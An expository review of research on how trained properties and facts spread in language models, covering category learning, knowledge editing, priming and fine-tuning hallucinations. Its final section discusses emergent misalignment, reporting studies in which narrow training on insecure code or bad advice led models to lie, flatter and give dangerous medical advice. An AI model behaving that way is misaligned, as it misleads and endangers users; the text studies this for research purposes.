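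Real properties can also temporarily spread too far. In the linear network, the prediction that salmon can fly strengthens and then weakens during training, because the network learns what salmon and canaries have in common before it learns how they differ.

The theory assumes that the network starts with almost no knowledge, so it describes pre-training better than fine-tuning. The order of learning also depends on the data. Saxe and colleagues show that if middle-level categories such as birds and fish differ enough, the distinction between them can have a larger singular value than the broader distinction and be learned first.

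### The order of learning in language models

Ordinary text seems to have the structure that the theory needs. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) noted that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to occur near each other in text. They proved that if this tendency falls steadily with distance in a balanced tree, the strongest components of the resulting word vectors separate broad branches and the weaker ones separate finer branches. They found this pattern in vectors from word2vec, an older method based on co-occurrence, and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B. For words about organisms, the second component separated animals from plants, and the next two separated birds from fish and flowers from trees. These vectors came from fully trained models, so they show which distinctions are strongest but not when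 the models learned them.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, tracked the order in which a two-layer language model learned categories from sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…". The model separated animals from plants by its 20th pass through the data. Finer groups, such as organisms that live in water, appeared between the 40th and 200th passes.

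Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, examined 450 copies of GPT-2 small, a model trained on ordinary text, saved at different points in its training. They compared the words it predicted after verbs of giving ("sell … to the") with those after verbs of motion ("walk … to the"). Predictions for the two classes began to differ 50 steps before predictions for verbs within a class did. For a second pair of classes, both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. Predictions for verbs within each class kept diverging until the end of training, long after the difference between the classes had peaked. In a simple program that only counted which words followed each verb, differences between individual verbs appeared before differences between classes, so the data alone don't force a model to learn the classes first.

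These results support the order of learning that the theory predicts. The direct test of whether the spread narrows would be to teach a model a new property at different points in its training, and none of the three studies did this.

### Eight invented items in a tree

Sobotka and colleagues came closer to such a test by following how a property spread while models learned invented categories. They continued pre-training existing models on ordinary text mixed with sentences about eight invented items. The items form a tree, with two groups of four that each split into two pairs. All eight items share two properties, each group of four shares two more, and each pair shares another two. No sentence names a category, so a model can discover the tree only from which items share properties.

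One item, such as bisder, also has a property of its own, called the probe property. The training text never gives this property to the other member of the pair, ruper, which is the target item. Each of the six remaining items has its own control property. The researchers then measured three probabilities:

- Memorisation is the probability of the probe property for bisder, on which the model learned it.
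- Induction within the category is the probability of the probe property for ruper.
- Induction across categories is the average probability of the six control properties for ruper.

The robin trial compares target items for a single property, whereas this design compares properties for a single target and so cancels out any general tendency of the model to attribute properties to ruper.

Sobotka and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights and OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion. Pythia suits this kind of study because Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) released copies of each model saved throughout its training. Except when varying the starting point, Sobotka and colleagues began with Pythia 160M about a third of the way through its original training. In each of the first 5,000 steps, four of the 32 text sequences contained invented facts,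 which made up about 2–4% of the tokens. The next 5,000 steps used only ordinary text.

To summarise the result in one number, they calculated the induction advantage:

induction advantage = average over sentence patterns of [ log *p*(probe property) − average of log *p*(control property) ]

where every probability is for ruper. Suppose that after "ruper gruffres", a model gives the probe adverb a probability of 0.20 and each of the six control adverbs 0.05. The advantage is log 0.20 − log 0.05 = 1.39, which means that the probe is four times as probable as a control. If a second sentence pattern gives 0.10 and 0.05, its advantage is 0.69, and the average is 1.04.

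The advantage can rise without more spread to ruper. If one of the six control adverbs fell from 0.05 to 0.0005 in the first sentence pattern, the advantage would rise from 1.39 to 2.15 with no change in the probe. The control average also mixes items that share four properties with ruper and items that share only two, so the advantage cannot show whether the spread declines gradually with distance in the tree.

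### Spread within and across the invented categories

In both Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, all three probabilities rose during training and then separated, with memorisation highest, induction within the category next, and induction across categories lowest. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the training text, the difference between the two kinds of induction disappeared. Bisder's property therefore spread to ruper more than to the other items because bisder and ruper shared other properties, not because of the particular words or their frequency.

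This only partly fits the broad-to-narrow prediction, because the spread became more selective with training but induction across categories rose instead of falling. Some of that rise probably reflects the models learning that these adverbs follow this verb at all. The models also learned the probe property at the same time as the tree, whereas Saxe and colleagues imagine teaching a new fact to a network at a fixed stage of knowledge. To reproduce that setup, researchers could save copies of a model as it learns the tree, teach each copy the same new property, and compare the spread at each distance.

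The hidden representations also came to match the tree. On average, cosine similarity was highest within pairs, lower between pairs in the same group of four, and lowest between groups. Sobotka and colleagues also used a clustering method that joins the eight items into pairs, the pairs into fours and the fours into one tree. It recovered the true tree perfectly from OLMo 2 1B and almost perfectly from Pythia 160M. It did not recover the tree from either model before they saw the invented facts. The method always produces a balanced tree, so recovering the true one means finding the right arrangement of items out of 315. These results confirm in language models what Saxe and colleagues derived for linear networks. However, Sobotka and colleagues report similarity and spread separately and do not test whether the more similar pairs in a given model also showed more spread.

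Both memorisation and the induction advantage faded within a few hundred steps once the invented facts stopped appearing in training. A model trained on a company's product range and then on something else could therefore lose both the product facts and its inferences from them.

The tree is tiny, perfectly balanced and free of exceptions, while real categories overlap and contain exceptions such as penguins. Sobotka and colleagues expect a larger or noisier tree to weaken the effect but not reverse it, though they have not tested this. The results also come from training on facts repeated thousands of times.

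As a partial check, the team repeated the experiment on Pythia 160M using the batch size from the model's original training, which was 32 times larger, so the invented facts made up only about 0.1% of the tokens. The three probabilities kept the same order, but they were lower and took longer to separate. Each fact still appeared in every step, so the check does not show what would happen if facts were rare.

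### The effect of more pre-training

With a few exceptions, the induction advantage was larger in models that had more pretraining before they were trained on the invented items. Sobotka and colleagues started Pythia 160M from checkpoints between 0 and 143,000 steps of pretraining, and OLMo 2 1B from checkpoints between 0 and 1.9 million steps. They used the same learning rate for every checkpoint of a given model, so the learning rate cannot explain the trend.

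The ordinary text contained nothing about bisder or ruper, so the extra training can't have taught the models this tree. It may have taught them something more general, such as treating words alike when they occur in similar contexts. Sobotka and colleagues compare the result to how children generalise more systematically as their knowledge of categories matures. For the robin trial, this suggests that a property taught to a half-trained model would be less confined to the category than one taught to a fully trained model.

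### Why did larger models show a smaller advantage?

With the same invented data, larger models had a smaller induction advantage. Pythia 70M had one of the largest advantages and Pythia 2.8B had a much smaller one. OLMo 2 7B also had a smaller advantage than OLMo 2 1B.

Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise each fact so quickly that they gain little from grouping the items. A smaller model that cannot store every combination fast enough would benefit from representing bisder and ruper as the same kind of thing. In their tests of the Pythia models, the larger ones memorised the probe property sooner and had a smaller induction advantage over the first 1,000 steps.

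The first finding agrees with *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), which reports that a model with 1 billion weights needed about 64 exposures to a text before it could recite much of it, a model with 3 billion about 32, and one with 8 billion 16. But the second finding is mostly the original result measured earlier in training. Memorisation speed and the advantage can both change with model size without one causing the other. A better test would compare the models at the point where each gives the taught fact the same probability, as when choosing the stopping point in the robin trial. If the larger models still showed a smaller advantage, memorisation speed would not be enough to explain it.

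Storage space is unlikely to explain the size effect. The whole tree amounts to 55 facts: the probe property, six control properties and 48 combinations of an item with a shared property. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) found that models of different sizes performed very similarly when the dataset was small enough for the smallest model to store. So if memorisation explains the effect, it must be through differences in how quickly models memorise.

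Memorising may not hinder generalising. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), models first memorised facts by rote and then learned to answer ordinary questions about some of them. Models that had spent longer memorising generalised better afterwards, though only to new wordings of a fact and not to other items.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, pre-trained OLMo models with between 4 million and 4 billion weights on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks. In one task, the model saw comparisons between pairs of 100 arbitrary tokens and had to work out the order of all 100. When the task was rare, only the larger models learned it, and they also got the right answers for pairs they had never seen. Between appearances of the task, training on ordinary text overwrote what the smaller models had learned about it. Huang and colleagues conclude that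 remembering examples for longer can help a model find the general rule.

The two studies may be compatible. Sobotka and colleagues put the invented facts in every batch, so even a model that forgets quickly would do well. If the facts were rarer, larger models might do better, because they could retain what bisder and ruper had in common until the next example appeared.

The learning rate could also explain part of the size effect, because each model in this comparison kept the rate from its original training, and developers usually train larger models at lower rates. Smaller steps may change the hidden representations less and leave the invented items in weaker groups, which could explain the smaller induction advantage. A lower rate would not explain why Sobotka and colleagues' larger models memorised faster, since it should slow them down. *TRAP* (2026) describes the same confound in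 a comparison where larger Pythia models seemed to memorise less than small ones, but the 1B model had trained at a tenth of the rate used for the 70M model.

The training data may also contain evidence against extending the probe property to ruper. Besides bisder and ruper, there are three pairs of items, and the two members of each pair have different control properties. These properties use the same verb as the probe property but a different adverb. From this pattern, a model could learn that each such property belongs to a single item, and that ruper should have its own. If larger models picked up this pattern sooner, their smaller advantage would come from following the data more closely. Researchers could test this by giving both members of each of the other pairs the same control property. If the size effect then disappeared, it would have come from the design of the data.

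The size effect has so far been consistent across two families of models, but its cause is uncertain. It also concerns invented items that are new to the model. By contrast, a large pre-trained model already represents robins and sparrows as similar, and memorising "robins can dax" quickly would not remove that similarity.

### Replacing an old set of categories

Categories sometimes change, for example when a company reorganises its products. To study this, Sobotka and colleagues trained models on one tree and then on a new one that regrouped the same eight items and gave them new shared properties. The models gradually stopped generalising along the old tree and learned to generalise along the new tree, but less strongly than models trained only on the new tree for the same number of steps.

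The researchers conclude that the old categories interfered with the new ones. This is plausible because the items' hidden representations would start out in the wrong groups. But the comparison models had also skipped the first round of training. Training another group of models first on a tree with different item names would separate the effect of the conflict from any effect of the extra training.

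### Categories in the prompt

The remaining experiments used Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B, because Pythia 160M could not reliably copy a property from the prompt to a later mention of the same item. Training covered only the shared properties, so both models learned the tree without seeing the probe or control properties. The prompt then stated which item had each probe or control property. After a few repetitions of this list, both models gave the probe property a higher probability for ruper than they gave the control properties. Categories learned in the weights can therefore guide how a model extends a property that it has seen only in the prompt.

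Before the final test, the models had learned a tree that paired the premise item with one target. The prompt then listed properties that paired it with another. As the list was repeated, the probe property came to spread more to the target paired in the prompt than to the one paired in training. A few repetitions in the prompt outweighed thousands of training steps, although the grouping learned in training was not durable, since it faded quickly without support.

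The prompt in this test stated the shared properties that the new grouping was based on. This may have made the grouping easier to use than a category name alone, which was often not enough for Llama-2 7B in the tests by Powell and colleagues.

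## Why does a changed fact miss some related facts and alter unrelated ones?

A model's answers about real facts can be wrong, unlike its answers about an invented property such as whether sparrows can dax. After Lionel Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, a model trained before the move would need new answers about his team and league, but not about his nationality. In practice, updating a fact often fails to correct the answers that depend on it, and it also damages answers that don't.

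### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the other changes that an edit to a fact makes necessary "ripple effects". They treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Lionel Messi, team and Inter Miami. An edit replaces the object or adds another. Earlier tests mainly checked whether the model could state the new fact in different words and still answer unrelated questions correctly. Cohen and colleagues added six kinds of question about facts no more than two steps from the edited fact. The examples below suppose that an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

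| Kind of question | Example | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who are Nicholas Carminowe's siblings? | Yes |
| Composition through the object | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Yes |
| Composition through the subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes |
| Other names | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes |
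| Preservation | Which siblings does Prince have besides Nicholas? | No |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

The benchmark has 2,000 edits that add recent facts from the public database Wikidata, 1,000 that falsify random facts and 1,000 that falsify facts about popular subjects. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions on average. The researchers counted only successful edits and only questions whose underlying facts the model could already state correctly, so the errors cannot come from facts it lacked before the edit.

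They tested three methods that change the weights. ROME makes a targeted change to a layer, MEMIT extends it to many facts at once, and MEND trains a second network to adjust the gradients so that the change stays local. Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66% across the models, which had between 1.5 and 20 billion weights and are now several generations old. The results for the smallest, GPT-2 XL, were (in %):

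| Kind of question | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Composition through the object | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Composition through the subject | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Relation specificity | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The last row is the most surprising. GPT-2 XL answered all of these questions correctly before the edit, but fewer than 40% of them afterwards. The methods did well only on other names for the subject, where accuracy was at least 86.8% in every setting. That test is fairly easy when the other name contains the original one, as with "Prince Roger Nelson".

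When an edit should have changed a related answer but the model got it wrong, the answer had usually still changed. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 errors for each combination of model and method. LLaMA 7B edited with ROME kept its old answer in 20.5% of the errors, avoided answering in 45% (for example, with "unknown"), and gave a wrong object or unrelated text in 34.5%. Across all combinations, the model kept its old answer in at most 32% of errors. These samples may include questions whose answers should have stayed the same. Every error on such a question is a change, so the figures could overstate how often an edit affected the facts that depended on it.

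Putting the new fact in the prompt worked much better than changing the weights. The researchers left the weights unchanged and began each question with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On the random facts, LLaMA's average accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 48.7% after ROME. Powell and colleagues later found a similar advantage when they changed an item's category. LLaMA could therefore work out many of the consequences of a new fact when it was in the prompt. After a change to the weights, the new fact affects an answer only if the question leads the model to use the changed weights in the right way. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't mention Prince, so the model has to retrieve his name before the edit can help.

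Editing facts about popular subjects caused more logical errors. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalisation was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that more facts depend on the edited one when its subject is popular, so more facts need updating.

### Gradient similarity

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a way to predict which related facts an edit would reach. Suppose an edit makes the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. In the benchmark, his main language should then become Arabic. Qin and colleagues reasoned that this would happen only if the model stored his citizenship and his language in similar weights. For a fact x and a related fact y, they calculated

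GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇*P*(answer to x), ∇*P*(answer to y))

where each gradient gives the effect of every weight on the probability of an answer before the edit. This is the tangent kernel for those two probabilities, divided by the lengths of both gradients. After a small gradient step on x,

change for y / change for x ≈ GradSim(x, y) × ‖∇*P*(answer to y)‖ / ‖∇*P*(answer to x)‖

GradSim leaves out the ratio of the two gradients' lengths. If GradSim is 0.5 and the gradient for y is twice as long as the one for x, a fine-tuning step on x should change both probabilities equally.

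GradSim is also only a rough approximation of the kernel's prediction because it uses the old answers, "United States" and "English", while a successful update depends on whether making "Syria" more likely also makes "Arabic" more likely. In addition, ROME and MEMIT, the methods Qin and colleagues used, make calculated changes to particular layers instead of taking a gradient step on all the weights.

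GradSim still predicted the outcome well. Its correlation with successful updating reached 0.85 in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B. But the results formed two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. A difference between two clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within each cluster, so the figure may overstate how well GradSim ranks the facts related to a successful edit.

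For facts that should stay the same, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in log probability. They take this as evidence that GradSim matters specifically where knowledge should change. The kernel doesn't explain such a difference, since nothing in the weights marks which answers ought to change. The correlation may be missing because they measured the change with its sign. An edit could raise the probability of some old answers and lower that of others, and these effects would cancel out in the correlation.

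Three kinds of failure show what gradient similarity can and cannot predict:

- **Negation.** After the edit, the models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the statement and its negation were very similar.
- **Repeating the new answer.** The models also answered "Syria" when asked about his language. The gradient for "Syria" as the answer to that question was closer to the edited fact than the gradient for "Arabic".
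- **Another language.** When Qin and colleagues edited a fact in English or Chinese and asked about it in the other language, the model mostly failed. Here the gradient similarity was close to zero.

The paper's abstract links such failures to very low gradient similarity, which can stop a change from reaching a fact that depends on it. This doesn't explain the failures with negation, where the trouble came from high similarity, which spreads the change to another fact whether or not it makes sense there.

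### Similarity between subjects

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, compared GradSim with a simpler measure, the cosine between two facts' hidden representations, taken from a single layer at the last token of each fact's subject. For each of three models, they picked 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and another fact, including pairs on unrelated topics. They measured how much the edit changed the model's output for the other fact, ignoring the direction of the change. Across five editing methods, the size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.92 with the cosine and 0.31 to 0.69 with GradSim.

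The result appears to support hidden similarity strongly, but the design of the comparison favoured that outcome. All five methods write a new fact into certain middle layers in a form that depends on the subject's vector there, so another subject whose vector overlaps with it will also trigger part of the change. In the same way, the sparrow's answer rose with the dot product between its vector and the robin's. Baser and colleagues measured the cosine at the last of those layers, close to where the damage arises. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every layer, so one layer's cosine may predict its effects less well. The team also chose pairs that covered a wide range of effects, which tends to give higher correlations than random pairs would.

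After many edits, the damage may no longer depend on how similar a fact is to the edited ones. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) linked facts with similar representations and measured how much edits raised perplexity, which is higher when a model finds a text less probable. They conclude that edits mainly disturb similar facts, but after 50 scattered edits with ROME, perplexity had risen by about the same amount for facts one link from an edited fact (981), two links away (1,002) and not linked to any edited fact (995).

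A June 2026 study, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), separated the facts that an edit should change from those it should leave alone. With five editing methods on GPT-J, the edits correctly updated an average of 62.5% of the facts that should change and damaged 64.7% of those that should not. The researchers then divided the edits into thirds by three features of the model before editing:

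| Feature before the edit | Facts that should change | Facts that should stay |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between gradients | More correct updates for most methods | Only a weak link with damage |
| Cosine between vectors at the edited layer | Most correct updates at moderate similarity | More damage at higher similarity |
| How tightly the facts that should stay cluster together | No comparable benefit | More damage in tighter clusters |

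So gradient similarity still helps predict successful updating, but it is less useful for predicting damage. The result for moderate similarity also makes sense. Changing Messi's team also requires changing his league and country of residence. If the model represents questions about two of these facts almost identically, a single change to a layer can hardly give them different answers.

Like Qin and colleagues, Huang and colleagues describe these patterns as correlations. Their editing method provides some experimental evidence, because it coordinates the changes to neighbouring facts and limits changes that would affect facts it should preserve. Removing this limit in LLaMA 3 8B lowered accuracy by 16 to 19 percentage points on the facts that should be preserved and by less than 2 on the facts that should change. The edit includes the neighbouring facts, though, so the method's better scores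 do not show that a single new fact spread correctly by itself.

These tests all check selected facts near an edit or in a fixed collection. *RippleBench* (2025) is more general. It retrieves topics at increasing distances in meaning from the edited one, writes questions about each, and compares the model's answers before and after the change. The resulting curve of damage against distance could show whether the effect declines gradually or also reaches distant topics.

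### Priming by a single text

Ordinary training on one text can also affect unrelated answers. For example, training on the text about joy and vermilion changed how a model described skin and sand. Sun and colleagues call this "priming", after the psychological effect in which one experience influences the response to the next.

Their dataset has 1,320 short texts, written by a language model, which range from true statements to randomly shuffled words. Each contains one of 12 keywords: three colours, three places, three jobs and three foods. In a separate experiment for each text, Sun and colleagues replaced one of the eight examples in a training batch with the text for 20 to 40 steps in a row. The rest of the training used ordinary instructions or Wikipedia articles. They then measured

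priming score = average over test prompts of (probability of the keyword after training / probability before)

The test prompts, such as "The color of the sand typically is", shared only the keyword's theme. If training raised the probability of "vermilion" from 0.001 to 0.05 after one prompt and from 0.01 to 0.02 after another, the ratios would be 50 and 2, and the score would be their average, 26. The same ratio for the original text measures memorisation.

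Sun and colleagues tried to predict priming before training from several features of the texts, including length and reading difficulty. The best predictor was the probability that the model gave the keyword in its text before training. Priming was common when this probability was below about 1 in 1,000 and rare when it was higher. The pattern appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. It also held among texts with the same keyword, which shared the same test prompts and starting probabilities on them, so it can't simply come from dividing by smaller starting probabilities. Three presentations of a text, 20 steps apart, were enough to produce the pattern.

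A constant tangent kernel would give a simple explanation for why a surprising text causes more priming. The model has to change more to learn such a text, and the log odds of "vermilion" after other colour prompts would rise by a fixed fraction of their rise in the trained text. Raising a probability from 0.00001 to 0.9 increases the log odds by 13.7, while raising it from 0.1 increases them by only 4.4. If the fraction were 0.3, the odds of "vermilion" after the sand prompt would become 61 times as high in the first case and 3.7 times as high in the second.

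Sun and colleagues tested a similar idea by tracking memorisation and priming over the first five training steps. Priming rose along with memorisation in PaLM 2, as the explanation predicts, but not in Llama or Gemma, and they say they don't yet understand the mechanism. When they put the texts in the prompt instead of training on them, the link between surprise and priming was much weaker.

They also found two ways to reduce priming. One is to rewrite the text so that the surprise is no longer concentrated in the keyword. For example, a text could lead up to vermilion through intermediate ideas. For the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, these "stepping stones" reduced the median score by 75% in PaLM 2 and by about 50% in Gemma 2B and Llama 7B, and the models still learned the original text. This is better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers deliberately changed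 the keyword's probability. The rewriting also changed the rest of the text, but simply paraphrasing the text or adding its logical consequences reduced priming less.

The other remedy discards the largest 8% of the weight updates. In PaLM 2, this reduced the median priming score by 96%, with little effect on memorisation or on the prediction of Wikipedia text. It gave similar results in the other two models. But when Sun and colleagues kept only the largest 15% of updates, both memorisation and priming survived. The model can therefore learn the text either from the largest updates alone or without them. Nobody has explained why the smaller updates cause so much less priming.

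### Invented places with familiar names

Training a model on new facts can also make it give wrong answers about facts it previously got right. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts the model could already recall and 8,000 it could not, then tested it on other facts it could recall before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these test facts reached 93% while the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed high when the training data contained only facts the model could already recall.

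The fall could have several causes. Training on unfamiliar facts might teach the model to answer whether or not it has learned the answer, which would affect all kinds of questions. The new facts might use up the model's limited storage, in which case the damage should depend mainly on how many are added. Or they might interfere with existing facts that the model represents in a similar way.

In April 2026, Kaplan and colleagues tested these explanations by teaching a model which countries invented places were in, then measuring its accuracy on real places it already knew. Some invented places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The type of question, the use of real countries as answers and the training procedure were the same for both. The model learned all the new facts in every condition,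 with between 1,000 and 1,000,000 invented places. With random identifiers, accuracy on the real places fell by 0 to 4 points, however many facts there were. With a million name-like places, it fell by 39 points.

The researchers then created two intermediate conditions by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like string with pieces like those in random identifiers. They measured how similar the names were to real cities before fine-tuning, and then trained the model on 10,000 facts in each condition.

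| Invented names | Average cosine with real cities | Fall in accuracy on real places (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This experiment is stronger evidence about cause than the correlations for edited facts. Among facts already in a model, those with similar representations may also be less firmly learned or more likely to share an answer, and either could explain the damage. Here the researchers chose the names and kept the other conditions the same, so the names must have caused the difference. Limited storage cannot be the main explanation, because a million facts with random identifiers did less damage than 10,000 with familiar-looking names. A general habit of answering cannot explain it either, because all the conditions trained that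 habit equally.

The experiment doesn't fully establish how the names caused the damage. Replacing part of "Bergadena" makes its hidden representation less similar to those of real cities, but it also removes word pieces that real names contain. Kaplan and colleagues support the role of hidden similarity by tracking the representations of real places during training. These representations moved by about 5% with random identifiers and 11% with name-like places, measured as one minus the cosine similarity to their starting positions. The extra movement is consistent with interference between similar representations, but shared word pieces could also have started it.

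To explain the effect, Kaplan and colleagues use essentially the same rule as for a network where only the readout changes. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, its score for Greece as the location of Milan changes by

learning rate × (effect of the new answer on "Greece") × (**k**(Bergadena)·**k**(Milan))

where **k** is a place's hidden representation. If Greece's score overtakes Italy's, the model gives the wrong country for Milan. Over many new facts, most of these pushes favour different countries and partly cancel out. What remains grows with the number of facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with Milan.

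This predicts the order of the four conditions, but the measured cosines do not fit the rule across different numbers of facts. An average cosine of 0.45 gives an average squared overlap of at least 0.20, so a million random identifiers should have a total of at least 200,000. The total for 10,000 name-like places cannot exceed 10,000, yet they did more damage than the identifiers. Much of the 0.45 may come from a component that all the inputs share. Because the invented places have many different countries as answers, training could correct most of the errors it causes. The damage would then depend on the similarity that remains after subtracting this component. Kaplan and colleagues say that their account predicts only orderings, and this is a reason not to use it to predict anything more.

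Self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy of itself, prevented most of the damage. In the experiment with 8,000 unknown facts, it reduced the fall in accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. In the experiment with invented places, it kept the movement of the representations near 5%. A penalty on changes to the weights did not help, so the benefit did not come simply from making the model change less.

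A model that answers wrongly after such training may still store the fact. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) trained models on new facts and found that their recall of old ones could collapse and then return, even though the old facts never appeared again. The fine-tuning had moved all the old representations together, which hid the facts without erasing them. In a pre-trained language model, recall recovered only when the answers to the new facts could not be predicted from their subjects. Measuring damage at only one point in training can therefore make a temporary shift look like lasting loss.

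### Shared wording or shared meaning?

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, reached a different conclusion about what makes errors spread from one task to another. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a year of death, a field of study and a university. They first taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B the facts about 2,000 of them, then fine-tuned it on 12 reasoning tasks, such as working out which broad field someone's subject belongs to. In one task, they replaced the known people with unknown ones.

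Performance fell on that task even for people the model knew, and it fell on other tasks too. To find out why, Dang and colleagues wrote four variants of each task, combining similar or different wording with the same or a different meaning. They compared each variant's fall in accuracy with the share of tokens it had in common with the original.

| Variant | Shared tokens | Fall in accuracy (%) |
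|---|---|---|
| Original task | 1.00 | 25.6 |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 0.97 | 18.8 |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 0.89 | 16.6 |
| Different wording, same meaning | 0.62 | 6.7 |
| Different wording, different meaning | 0.52 | 5.9 |

Changing the wording reduced the damage by 11 or 12 points, while changing the meaning reduced it by only 1 or 2. Even that small reduction may come from wording, since the variants with a different meaning also shared fewer tokens with the original.

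Dang and colleagues trace the errors to attention, the process by which a model draws on information from other tokens in the text. After training on unknown people, the model attended less to the person's name and relied more on the words around it. Similar wording in another task would then trigger the same reliance. Penalising changes to the output of the attention layers reduced errors on questions of the affected type and on real-world questions. Ending the training with a small set of known facts also helped, and was more effective than mixing the same facts in throughout. When these final facts made up 20% of the training data, the model did nearly as well on simple questions as one trained only on known facts.

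Several of the failures that Qin and colleagues found fit this account. A statement and its negation share almost all their words, and the edit wrongly affected both. The same fact in English and Chinese has the same meaning but shares few tokens, and the edit mostly failed to carry over to the other language. We would expect both failures if changes follow wording more than meaning, at least in these models.

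The two studies, however, varied different parts of the input. Kaplan and colleagues changed the names and kept the question the same, while Dang and colleagues changed the question and drew all the names from the same pool. A new fact could therefore affect other answers through both similar subjects and similar questions. Shared wording also doesn't rule out hidden similarity as an explanation, because sentences with the same words usually have similar hidden representations. Dang and colleagues did not report how similar the model's representations of their variants were before fine-tuning. If the variants with similar wording also had much more similar representations, hidden similarity could explain both sets of results.

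Shared wording is a weaker explanation for why daxing spreads more from robins to sparrows than from robins to salmon, because the test sentences differ only in the animal they name.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing what the invented names mean before teaching the new facts. They could first train a model on texts that describe some of the random identifiers as towns, with mayors and railway stations, until their hidden representations were as close to those of real cities as Bergadena's is. The texts could also describe some of the name-like strings as minerals until their representations moved away from those of cities. The model would then learn which country each town or mineral came from. If hidden similarity causes the damage, learning about the towns with random identifiers should harm the model's knowledge of real cities. If shared word pieces cause it,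 learning about the minerals with city-like names should do more harm.

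## Does hidden similarity also predict how trained attitudes and behaviour spread?

Fine-tuning can also teach a model a way of responding, such as giving careless advice or flattering the user. Here the premise items are the prompts in the training data, the property is the way of responding, and the target items are other prompts. Unlike daxing, these behaviours aren't new to the model, because its pre-training text contains plenty of careless advice and flattery. Training also tends to use hundreds or thousands of examples instead of one sentence.

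Much of the research concerns emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad answers makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. For example, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned to write insecure code and then lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

The bad behaviour may spread mainly to prompts that the model represents as similar to the training prompts. Similarity could then explain the spread, as it does for robins and sparrows. Alternatively, training could strengthen a general trait or "persona" that affects all conversations, in which case a prompt's similarity to the training prompts should matter little.

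### Distance from the training prompts

The most direct test comes from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations of model and training data. Before fine-tuning each model, they averaged its hidden representations of the training prompts and measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) from this average to its representation of each of 822 real user questions that a model could answer harmfully. Another language model then rated the fine-tuned models' answers for harm from 0 to 100.

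Questions closer to the training prompts got more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Without the bad training, the correlation was only −0.07, so the closer questions don't just invite harmful answers from any model. However, both figures use averages over groups of up to 20 questions, at the layer that gave the best result, which makes the relationship look stronger than it would for single questions at a layer chosen in advance.

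For the three advice datasets, the closer questions were also more open-ended, and a request for an opinion leaves more room for bad behaviour than a request for a translation. The insecure code dataset largely lacked this confound and still showed the effect.

Vector length also matters here. After training on insecure code, Gemma 3 27B gave more harmful answers to questions that were farther away in straight-line distance, the opposite of the result for cosine distance. The vectors pointed in almost the same direction but differed greatly in length, and harm rose with length. The same pattern would be expected in the readout-only network, because a longer vector has a larger dot product with the trained item.

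Li and colleagues also rewrote the training content in different formats. Misaligned answers to ordinary questions were on average 52.5% less common when the content was written as code instead of advice. But distance did not predict the effect of small changes to the test questions. When the researchers paraphrased eight questions or added random tokens to them, the amount of harm varied widely, but its correlation with distance was only between −0.23 and 0.07.

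### How the hidden representations move

If similarity explains the spread, training should move the hidden representations of similar prompts in similar ways. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined this in three settings in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. In the first, they tested a general model trained on risky financial advice on 1,414 everyday questions. In the other two, they tested a coding model, trained on either the same advice or insecure code, on 320 questions about harmful topics.

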